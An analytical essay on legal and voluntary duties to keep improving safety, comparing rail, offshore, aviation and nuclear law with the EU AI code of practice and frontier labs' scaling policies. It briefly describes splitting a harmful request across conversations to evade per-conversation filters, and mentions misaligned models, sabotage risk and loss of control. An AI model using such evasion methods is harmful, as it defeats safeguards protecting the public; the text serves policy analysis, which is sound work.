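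A 2018 Commission regulation requires railway companies to continually improve the adequacy and effectiveness of their safety management systems. They must also motivate staff to take part in improving safety and have a strategy for improving their safety culture, both of which ISO 9001 leaves to managers. *Continual improvement*, an entry in the glossary of the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces ISO's definition of the term and its note that the process "generally leads to corrective action" or preventive action. On that reading, much of continual improvement consists of fixing and preventing problems.

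Norway's rules for offshore oil and gas are stricter. Section 23 of the Management Regulations requires the responsible company to "continuously improve health, safety and the environment". The company must identify what needs improvement, take measures and evaluate their effects. The rule binds companies directly and requires them to improve safety itself, so better record-keeping alone would not be enough. A separate rule requires companies to reduce risk beyond the legal minimum as far as possible, unless the costs are significantly disproportionate to the benefit.

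The United States uses the same words for a much weaker duty. Part 5 of its aviation regulations requires airlines and certain other companies to have a safety management system. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous improvement* (section 5.75) is a single sentence requiring these companies to have processes "to correct safety performance deficiencies" that they identify in their own assessments. The definitions in Part 5, as given in the eCFR (the government's online edition), describe safety assurance as ensuring that an organisation "meets or exceeds its safety objectives", so meeting them is enough.

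Despite its heading, section 5.75 belongs with the duties to maintain effectiveness. Suppose an airline aims for fewer than two badly flown approaches per 1,000 landings and has 1.5. If its assessments find no deficiency, section 5.75 doesn't require it to reach 1.2. The airline must still look for new hazards and changes in its operating environment. If somebody starts jamming satellite navigation near one of its airports, it has to assess that risk and may need new safeguards.

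The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nevertheless expected safety to rise. Its 2015 rule creating the duty for airlines, *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders*, gives improving safety as its purpose. The expectation is plausible, because a company that keeps finding and correcting deficiencies should become safer over time even if no law requires it to exceed its objectives. A later FAA rule, *Safety Management Systems*, extended the duty to operators of commuter flights, on-demand flights and commercial air tours, but Section 5.75 still requires companies only to correct deficiencies. The international standard behind such rules doesn't require improvement either, since the International Civil Aviation Organization asks companies to "maintain or continuously improve" the effectiveness of their systems.

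### When is a duty to improve breached?

A company can always improve something, so critics can reasonably ask when it has broken an open-ended duty to improve. If nobody can tell, the duty is either unenforceable or open to arbitrary punishment. Regulators have mostly avoided this problem by enforcing narrower requirements.

European law requires railway safety to improve where reasonably practicable, but the statistical test used to monitor it checks only whether safety has been maintained, so a country can pass without improving. Under a method that the European Commission adopted in 2009, the railway agency compares each country's accident record with reference values calculated from earlier years. The method allows for chance variation, because a single serious accident can distort a small country's figures. A country whose safety has probably deteriorated must explain why and, where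 appropriate, submit a plan for improving it.

Norway's regulator has acted when a company failed to learn from earlier accidents. In 2010, Statoil (now Equinor) nearly lost control of a well on its Gullfaks C platform, six years after a gas blowout at its Snorre A platform. The regulator ordered the company to commission an independent assessment of why the measures it took after earlier accidents, including Snorre A, had not worked as intended on Gullfaks. The regulator could point to a known weakness, promised measures and a second accident, so it did not need to calculate how much Statoil should have improved. A strict duty to maintain effectiveness would probably have supported the same order, because the earlier measures had not worked.

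The American rule makes this kind of enforcement easiest. *Safety Management System* (2026), a volume of the FAA's handbook for its inspectors, covers how to plan, observe and evaluate checks of a company's system, and it cites section 5.75 among its legal bases. An inspector can take the deficiencies that the company found in its last assessment and ask what it did about each one. But a company whose assessment is superficial will have fewer deficiencies to correct. An inspector can challenge an assessment that overlooks obvious hazards, but only because the assessment is a legal duty too.

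The objection is therefore right about the amount of improvement. ISO 9001 auditors can hardly ever fault a company for improving too little, and the railway and offshore examples are based on deterioration and repeated failure. But a company still breaches an open-ended duty if it has no process for improving or ignores a known weakness.

A regulator of frontier AI would have trouble copying the railway method, which needs years of comparable accident counts. The most serious AI risks have no such record, and each new model changes what the counts would measure. A duty to fix known weaknesses is easier to enforce. If outside testers report a way around a developer's filter in March and the same method still works in September, an inspector can find a breach without a theory of how fast safety should improve.

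## Duties to match the state of the art

Under a state-of-the-art duty, a regulator can require a company to match what others have already achieved, instead of deciding how much it should improve. The requirement rises without new legislation whenever somebody proves that a better method works. A company can fall short of the duty even if its safeguards work as well as they did last year.

The main example in AI is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

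### What the EU code requires

*Article 55* of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, such models are currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft and attack. The article mentions the state of the art only when describing the protocols and tools for evaluation.

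The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, goes much further. In recital (a), signatories accept that they should update their risk management regularly as capabilities improve and emerge, and that this will "often" mean adopting at least the state of the art. A signatory may use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk. For example, if a model fails even the simplest intrusion tasks when experts try hard to help it, its developer may not need the most elaborate tests of what a skilled attacker could do with it.

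Under recital (f), the duty does not tie every company to one method. If a company can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, the code treats this as an advance in the state of the art that others should consider adopting. A filter therefore counts as an advance if it blocks as many attacks at half the cost, or if it stops requests about biological weapons without hindering medical research.

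Measure 1.3 turns this into a routine. A signatory must keep its safety framework "at least state-of-the-art" and reassess it every 12 months after putting a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that it is failing to follow it. The measure gives three examples of such grounds:

- The company is about to change how it develops models, in a way that could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable.
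- A serious incident or near miss, involving its own model or a similar one, suggests that a risk is already unacceptable.
- The risks have changed materially, for instance because safeguards have become less effective or a model has gained new capabilities.

The assessment must consider how the company develops and uses its models now and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months. Whenever the company updates the framework, it must explain the changes in a log and, within five business days, give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

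The three examples do not include a better practice at another company. A signatory would still have to respond to such a practice eventually, because it must keep its framework at the state of the art, but the yearly assessment may be the only firm deadline.

### Stricter for tests than for safeguards

The code defines "best practice" as the method that providers of these models accept among themselves as the best at the time. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A company that matches all its rivals could therefore still fall short of the state of the art if university researchers have published a better method.

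However, the code requires the state of the art mainly for finding and measuring risks, which includes model evaluations, estimates of how likely and how severe harm is, and tests of how well safeguards work. The safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against attackers. Under the code's definition, an appropriate measure can be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A developer must therefore use the best available methods to test a safeguard such as a filter, but it may keep an old filter that passes.

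This is still stricter than the draft of EN 18286, which required a provider to monitor the state of the art but not to adopt it.

### Signatories, enforcement and guidance

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the other signatories are small companies, and the chapter matters only to the few that provide the most advanced models. Meta declined to sign, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. These companies must still comply with Article 55 if they offer the most advanced models in the EU, but they have to show their compliance in some other way.

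CSET says signing the code brings a presumption of conformity, but according to the code's own objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These penalties are for breaking the Act. A signatory that departs from the code doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses its easiest way to show compliance. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance,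 according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office has few people to examine the answers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

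A company that wants to know whether its practice is still state of the art gets little official help. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the code for giving too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into a working system. DG CNECT's October 2026 report gives detailed advice, including a checklist, but that advice is about how companies should allocate responsibility for risk. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to decide which measures qualify as state of the art, how to settle competing claims or when to raise expectations. Courts have dealt with similar questions.

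### The Kalkar decision and Germany's three tiers

In the 1970s, a farmer sued to stop a fast breeder reactor near his land at Kalkar, on the lower Rhine. German nuclear law allowed a licence only if the applicant had taken the precautions necessary according to the "state of science and technology". A court in Münster doubted that parliament could regulate such a dangerous technology with such a vague phrase, and referred the case to the Federal Constitutional Court.

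In August 1978, the Constitutional Court upheld the law. It reasoned that fixed technical rules in a statute would hold back the technology and public protection. An open phrase lets the authorities apply the latest knowledge to each decision, which the court called a dynamic protection of fundamental rights. The court also explained how German law uses three standards.

- **Generally recognised rules of technology.** A safeguard becomes compulsory once most practitioners accept it. An authority can find this out fairly easily, but the law always lags behind the newest methods.
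- **State of technology.** A safeguard becomes compulsory once it is at the front of technical development, even if most companies don't use it yet. The authority has to get involved in engineers' disputes about what is necessary and feasible. German air pollution law uses this standard.
- **State of science and technology.** A precaution becomes compulsory once the latest scientific knowledge shows that it is necessary, whether or not engineers can build it. If they can't, the authority must refuse the licence. This is the nuclear standard.

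German versions of EU laws usually translate "state of the art" as *Stand der Technik*, the state of technology. The code's definition fits that standard quite well, while its "best practice" is closer to the generally recognised rules.

Even the nuclear standard allows some risk. The court required operators to make serious harm practically impossible, according to the best scientific judgement. Any uncertainty beyond the limits of practical reason is a residual risk that everyone has to bear.

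The decision concerned new licences. Already licensed plants did not automatically have to adopt each advance, but authorities could order additional safeguards where necessary. In 2010, parliament required operators of existing plants to add suitable and proportionate safeguards as science and technology progressed. AI developers face the same problem with models already on the market.

### The British test of reasonable practicability

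British law starts from the risk and the burden of reducing it. The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The judgment is the source of the gross disproportion test, under which an employer may omit a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The coal board lost because it had not shown this.

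Parliament made "reasonably practicable" the basis of the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The Health and Safety Executive expects companies to start with their industry's good practice and consider whether their circumstances require more.

Under this test, a safeguard can become compulsory for one company and not for another because they face different risks, even if no competitor has adopted it. A fall in price alone can create the duty, so a company that rightly rejected a safeguard five years ago may have to buy it today. The Kalkar standard leaves less room to consider cost, since an operator that can't afford a necessary precaution doesn't get a licence.

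The AI Act draws on both ways of thinking. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* explains the Act's controls through precaution, which favours acting before the evidence is complete, and proportionality, which limits the regulatory burden.

### When a rival would have to follow

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, sell equally capable chatbots. Both use filters that judge one conversation at a time. Attackers have learned to split an intrusion into ten harmless-looking questions and ask each in a separate conversation.

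In January 2027, Alder introduces a monitor that links an account's requests over several weeks. Alder also builds a test set of 100 split attacks. The monitor stops 80 of them, and the old filter stops 30. Alder publishes the test set and results in March, and an independent laboratory reproduces the results in June. By the end of 2028, most developers use a similar monitor.

| Standard | What makes the monitor compulsory | When Birch must follow |
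|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules | Most developers accept it | Around the end of 2028 |
| State of technology | Good evidence shows that it works in practice | Probably June 2027 |
| State of science and technology | Research shows that protection against split attacks is necessary | Perhaps March 2027, or earlier if other research had already shown the danger |
| Reasonably practicable | Its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes | As soon as Birch can get it at such a cost |

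British law sets no exact ratio for gross disproportion. If the monitor prevented €2 million of expected harm, Birch would probably have to install it at a cost of €3 million a year, but probably not at €60 million a year.

Under the EU code, Alder's test set would affect Birch before the monitor does. For each model, a signatory gives the AI Office a report that justifies why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code gives a material improvement in evaluation methods as an example. Birch would therefore have to reassess its model using split attacks, for which the code allows a "reasonable amount of time". But if Birch wants to release a stronger model in May, it must complete a full assessment first.

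Birch then learns that 70 of 100 split attacks get past its filter. If it can still justify the risk as acceptable, it may keep the filter. Otherwise it must reduce the risk before going ahead, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime. Under recital (f), it could limit the riskiest functions to users whose identity it has checked instead of copying Alder's monitor, provided it can show that this works at least as well.

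If Birch ignored the March results, the question should come up in its next yearly framework assessment. The code also requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models, unless their capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have stayed the same. A developer that hasn't changed its model can therefore skip the six-monthly report even while attackers improve, unless it notices that the old justification no longer holds.

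### Nobody may know which practice is best

A duty to match best practice works only if someone can identify that practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world is still limited. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that outsiders can't easily compare developers' tests for biological risks, because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Developers also decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Martino Lena wants them to disclose these decisions using a public taxonomy, but the taxonomy would not prescribe what they should decide.

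Eder and colleagues instead propose letting anyone, including academics and civil society groups, submit evidence for a better measure. The AI Office, supported by a panel of independent scientists, would then decide whether the measure is technically feasible, whether its benefit justifies the burden, and whether outsiders can verify the claims. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the same proposal, recommends a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. Alder's monitor would probably qualify in June, after the independent laboratory had confirmed the results.

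This would give companies a clear date, which they lack today. It would also add a delay, and the AI Office would need enough experts to judge each claim. The office can already ask signatories why they chose a method, since the code requires them to record their reasons. By comparing the answers, it could learn things that no single company knows.

The objection is also weaker than it looks, because a regulator rarely needs to know which method is best. To criticise Birch, it only needs evidence that a feasible alternative is clearly better, and blocking 80 attacks to Birch's 30 would be enough. Telling which method is better is much harder for dangers such as losing control of a model, because researchers have few real cases to check their tests against.

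### The regulated companies set the practice

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and the code defines best practice as what these companies accept. If they all reject an expensive safeguard, it never becomes best practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared the code's third draft with companies' own documents. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures, which suggests the drafters built largely on promises the industry had already made.

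CSET, by contrast, judges that the final chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both findings can be true, because a company can mention a measure in a policy without fully carrying it out. But if CSET is right, the industry did not simply write down what it was already doing.

Eder and colleagues reply that the state of the art, unlike best practice, does not depend on the companies' approval. A university laboratory can advance it if other experts can check the work. Regulators can also look to other industries, as DG CNECT did when it compared the code's rules on responsibility with best practices in other safety-critical fields. Competition may also help. Once Alder has paid for its monitor, it has a reason to tell the AI Office how well the monitor works, because Birch may then have to pay for one too.

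Competition can also lower the standard. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which address cases where a company might advance its models' capabilities because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. These clauses tie a company's safety to its most careless rival, unlike a state-of-the-art duty, which ties it to the most careful. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office emphasised that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

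### The best available practice may be inadequate

If Alder had never built its monitor, every developer could match the state of the art with a filter that stops 30 of 100 split attacks. This is a realistic worry, because Stelling and colleagues gave a low score even to the industry's leading practices combined.

A state-of-the-art duty can't solve this problem alone, so it needs a limit on the risk itself. The Kalkar standard sets one by requiring an authority to refuse the licence if nobody can build the necessary protection. In Britain, HSE's 2001 guidance treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as normally intolerable, however much it would cost to reduce.

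The EU code has a limit of this kind too. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, even if their safeguards are the best in the world. They set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves, mostly in terms of what the model can do. CSET argues that a company can't easily relax its criteria just before a release because it has to define them in advance. But the company can amend its framework if it records the reason and sends the AI Office the new version. These requirements make it harder to relax the criteria quietly, but they don't ensure that the criteria were strict enough to begin with.

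The AI Office could challenge weak criteria, but it has no equivalent of the nuclear licence, which required a reactor operator to convince the authority before starting up. An AI developer can release a model on the day it submits its report, so the office may not find out that the safeguards are inadequate until people are already using the model.

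## Duties triggered by model capabilities

A capability-triggered duty depends on what a developer's own models can do, so it can rise before any competitor has shown a better way. AI companies imposed such duties on themselves before any law did, starting with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy substantially, most of all in February 2026, when it dropped the idea of pausing if its safeguards fell behind.

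### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, describes the original as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, for example in areas relevant to biological weapons, the company must introduce stricter safeguards.

1. **Describe the threat.** Anthropic worries that a person with an ordinary science degree could use a model to make and release a dangerous pathogen.
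2. **Set the threshold.** The model reaches it when it can significantly help such a person to do so.
3. **Choose the safeguards.** They include classifiers (smaller models that block dangerous requests and answers) and protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it.
4. **Test each new generation.** From October 2024, Anthropic had to carry out a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. It also had to do so after six months of improvements to an already trained model.
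5. **Act on the result.** If the model has reached the threshold, or the company can't rule it out, the safeguards must be in place. If they aren't ready, the model has to wait.

The last step gives the duty force because it can hold up a model's training or release. In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures.

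When duties depend on a model's capabilities, most of the burden falls on developers of more dangerous models, and developers of weak models have little to do. But this works only if tests can show when a model reaches the threshold that triggers the duties.

### What the first tiers achieved

Versions 1 and 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. In May 2025, it activated ASL-3 for the first time, mainly because of the risk that a model could help novices with chemical or biological weapons.

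In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on version 3, argues that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards) without something like the RSP. Besides good classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to build them into products and keep them cheap to run, other staff to answer customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and the cloud companies that sold the models to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities, and the old policy gave colleagues a reason to insist on the work.

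He is less sure about security. The policy led the company to concentrate on a few prominent measures, especially limits on how much data could leave its network, and he worries that more ordinary security work suffered. The old policy also made some demands that the company could not fully meet. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy changelog that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushing made the tests worse. The reason is sensible, but the extension also shows how easily a company can relax its own rule after missing it.

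Anthropic made a similar adjustment in May 2025, just before ASL-3 was due to apply. It narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee with access to the weights. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic explained that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to mass misuse, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. Both points may be right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the company corrected a badly drafted requirement or lowered one it was about to miss.

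### When tests can't show whether a model has crossed the line

Judging whether a model had crossed the threshold caused more trouble than the safeguards did. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite having supported a large randomised trial. The company's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that a novice could succeed in a laboratory with a model's help. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but stronger models are available by the time one ends.

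Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. This is a good rule as long as the safeguards aren't too burdensome. Applying ASL-3 to a model that didn't need it meant running some classifiers unnecessarily and annoying some customers. If the next threshold had required the company to stop training for two years, the same caution would have imposed a much greater burden, and the people judging the uncertain evidence would have known that.

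The same problem soon arose with automated research. Version 2 had a threshold for models that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company would have had to explain how it had acceptably reduced the risk from misaligned models (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend). On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3 removed the threshold.

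### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
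| A model reaches a new threshold | Anthropic must have the matching safeguards | Anthropic carries out its own, usually weaker, plan |
| The safeguards are not ready | Pause or delay, with an exception for reckless competitors | No general duty to pause |
| Protection of model weights against hostile states | Expected at a higher tier | Recommended for the industry |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Anthropic must "maintain or improve" them |
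| A competitor has a better safeguard | No commitment to match it | A significant effort to match it at similar or lower cost |

The promise to maintain or improve ASL-3 is the closest the policy comes to a duty that can rise but not fall. Anthropic may change the details, but the overall measures must stay at least as robust, with classifiers no weaker than its first generation. Even if the safeguards stay as robust, they could protect people less if attackers get better at jailbreaks. Anthropic's own recommendation for this threshold is that a developer must make a strong argument that users are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to keep meeting that recommendation, but it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

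For future safeguards, Anthropic relies mainly on making its goals public. It must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, and the company may change them, though it promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. One goal was to build a method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. The Roadmap lets Anthropic choose easier subjects to work on, as a duty to improve continually would, but it also lets outsiders see what the company chose.

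Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report covering its released models and the more dangerous ones it uses internally. The report has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, explain why the benefits justify it, and list noteworthy changes to safeguards since the last report. An earlier report on ASL-3 showed the value of such reporting. Karnofsky says that when staff later proposed weakening a classifier or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

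The policy still requires delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither requirement applies in an ordinary race, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The duty to match a competitor's better safeguard does apply there, like a small state-of-the-art duty. However, Anthropic need not delay a model to fulfil it.

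### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that developers face a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on all of them, so a company that stops development on its own may only let competitors with weaker safeguards take the lead, and lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Some of the requirements were also more than a single company could meet. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

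Karnofsky also argues that the old policy made honest assessment harder. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, which would have hurt the company badly and, in his view, brought little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to grow. A strict duty can therefore make the test that triggers it less reliable, especially when the company bound by the duty also judges the results.

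He also thinks people are motivated only by goals they can reach. Staff worked urgently towards ASL-3 because it was hard but possible. ASL-4 seemed so remote that their only options were long shots and the gradual improvements they would have made anyway.

These arguments support moderate thresholds with achievable safeguards, but they support giving up the pause only if nobody can make the other companies stop too. Karnofsky agrees that the industry can't keep risk low voluntarily. A regulator that applied the same threshold to every developer would remove much of the collective action problem, at least among the companies it could reach, though each company would still be under pressure to find that its model falls just below the threshold.

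### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

Critics focus on what Anthropic had led people to believe. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted them had not read the policy. It also quotes another critic, Oliver Habryka, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. People relied on such assurances when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it.

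Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Version 2 also let it lower its safeguards if another developer posed a serious risk by reaching a threshold without equivalent protection. Mowshowitz replies that this exception seemed meant for emergencies, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold. He fears that "the others are worse" will become an excuse for almost any release.

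Mowshowitz nevertheless thanks Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to break the old rule, and Habryka thinks abandoning an unworkable policy was right. Their complaint is that a company that makes a promise to gain trust should face consequences for withdrawing it, even for good reasons. Otherwise, its next commitments are less credible. Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a high cost.

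Williams and Freund take a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. They disliked the update at first, mainly because without the pause Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on a closer reading because they had already thought a real pause unlikely, saw value in the Roadmap and Risk Reports, and preferred an honest policy to a strict one that the company would not follow. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and other companies may copy the weaker promise without the added transparency.

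They also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made without solving the collective action problem, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. This criticism is fair. Anthropic dropped the pause because one company can't stop alone, but that doesn't explain why it promised so little in its place.

Both sides agree that Anthropic would probably not have paused under the old policy. They disagree about whether a commitment has value when the company is unlikely to keep it. The old commitment had some value, because fear of embarrassment helped Anthropic reach ASL-3. But complying then took some effort and annoyed some customers, so this is little evidence of how well a duty would work if complying could make Anthropic lose its place in the industry.

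### The automated research threshold in November 2026

Under its new policy, Anthropic considers its automated research threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. For example, if better training methods and more computing power together multiply effective compute by 9 in a normal year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one and multiply effective compute by 81.

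AI's effect on the pace of progress is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without it. Anthropic revised the wording of its threshold in April and again in July 2026. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if progress holds steady only because automation makes up for a slowdown elsewhere.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the unredacted version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, though most of the researchers involved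 at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's public report and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it has already happened, so a company that waits for proof will add its safeguards late.

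Under version 2, such a finding would have brought heavy security requirements and perhaps a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must carry out projects that were mostly on its Roadmap already. These include ambitious security research and keeping complete, central records of its critical AI development work, which AI searches for signs of sabotage or misconduct. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any Risk Report on highly capable models if the public version omits important information.

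Karnofsky could reasonably see the declaration as support for his argument, since Anthropic reported a threshold early once doing so no longer threatened its business. A critic could answer that Anthropic made the declaration readily because it required so little. One case can't settle this, and Anthropic may have had legal reasons for the filing, since a company selling shares has to disclose important risks.

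Outsiders can't fully check the judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. This concern is plausible and will probably arise whenever a threshold concerns the company's own research methods.

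Anthropic then slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November, its chief executive Dario Amodei announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), he also announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the main training run for the company's next model. Press reports stressed different parts of the announcement. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with the training delay, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

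These steps go beyond the company plan in version 3.4, which requires neither a 14-day wait nor a training delay at this threshold. A company can evidently slow down without a binding rule, and the policy explicitly leaves Anthropic free to do so. But nobody could have forced Anthropic to wait six weeks instead of two, and it can end the experiment when it likes. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. It is also debatable whether the delay is long enough, and sets Anthropic back enough, to count against Mowshowitz's prediction.

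### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, like Anthropic, makes its safeguards depend on competitors. In April 2025, six months after version 2 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

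That version of OpenAI's framework is otherwise closer to the original if-then design, with two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must be in place during development. The second rule matters because a company can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before any customer uses it.

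Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Its 2025 versions provide for early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Before a general release, the company must make a case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. But Google DeepMind warned that some safeguards do little for society unless everyone adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic followed the same reasoning a year later when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

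All three companies therefore have a duty that rises with capabilities but that they can relax under certain conditions. OpenAI's conditions are the most specific, because it must make a public statement and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic has promised more reporting. When a comparison with competitors plays a major role in its decision to go ahead, the Risk Report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard its public mission.

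### State laws that enforce companies' own frameworks

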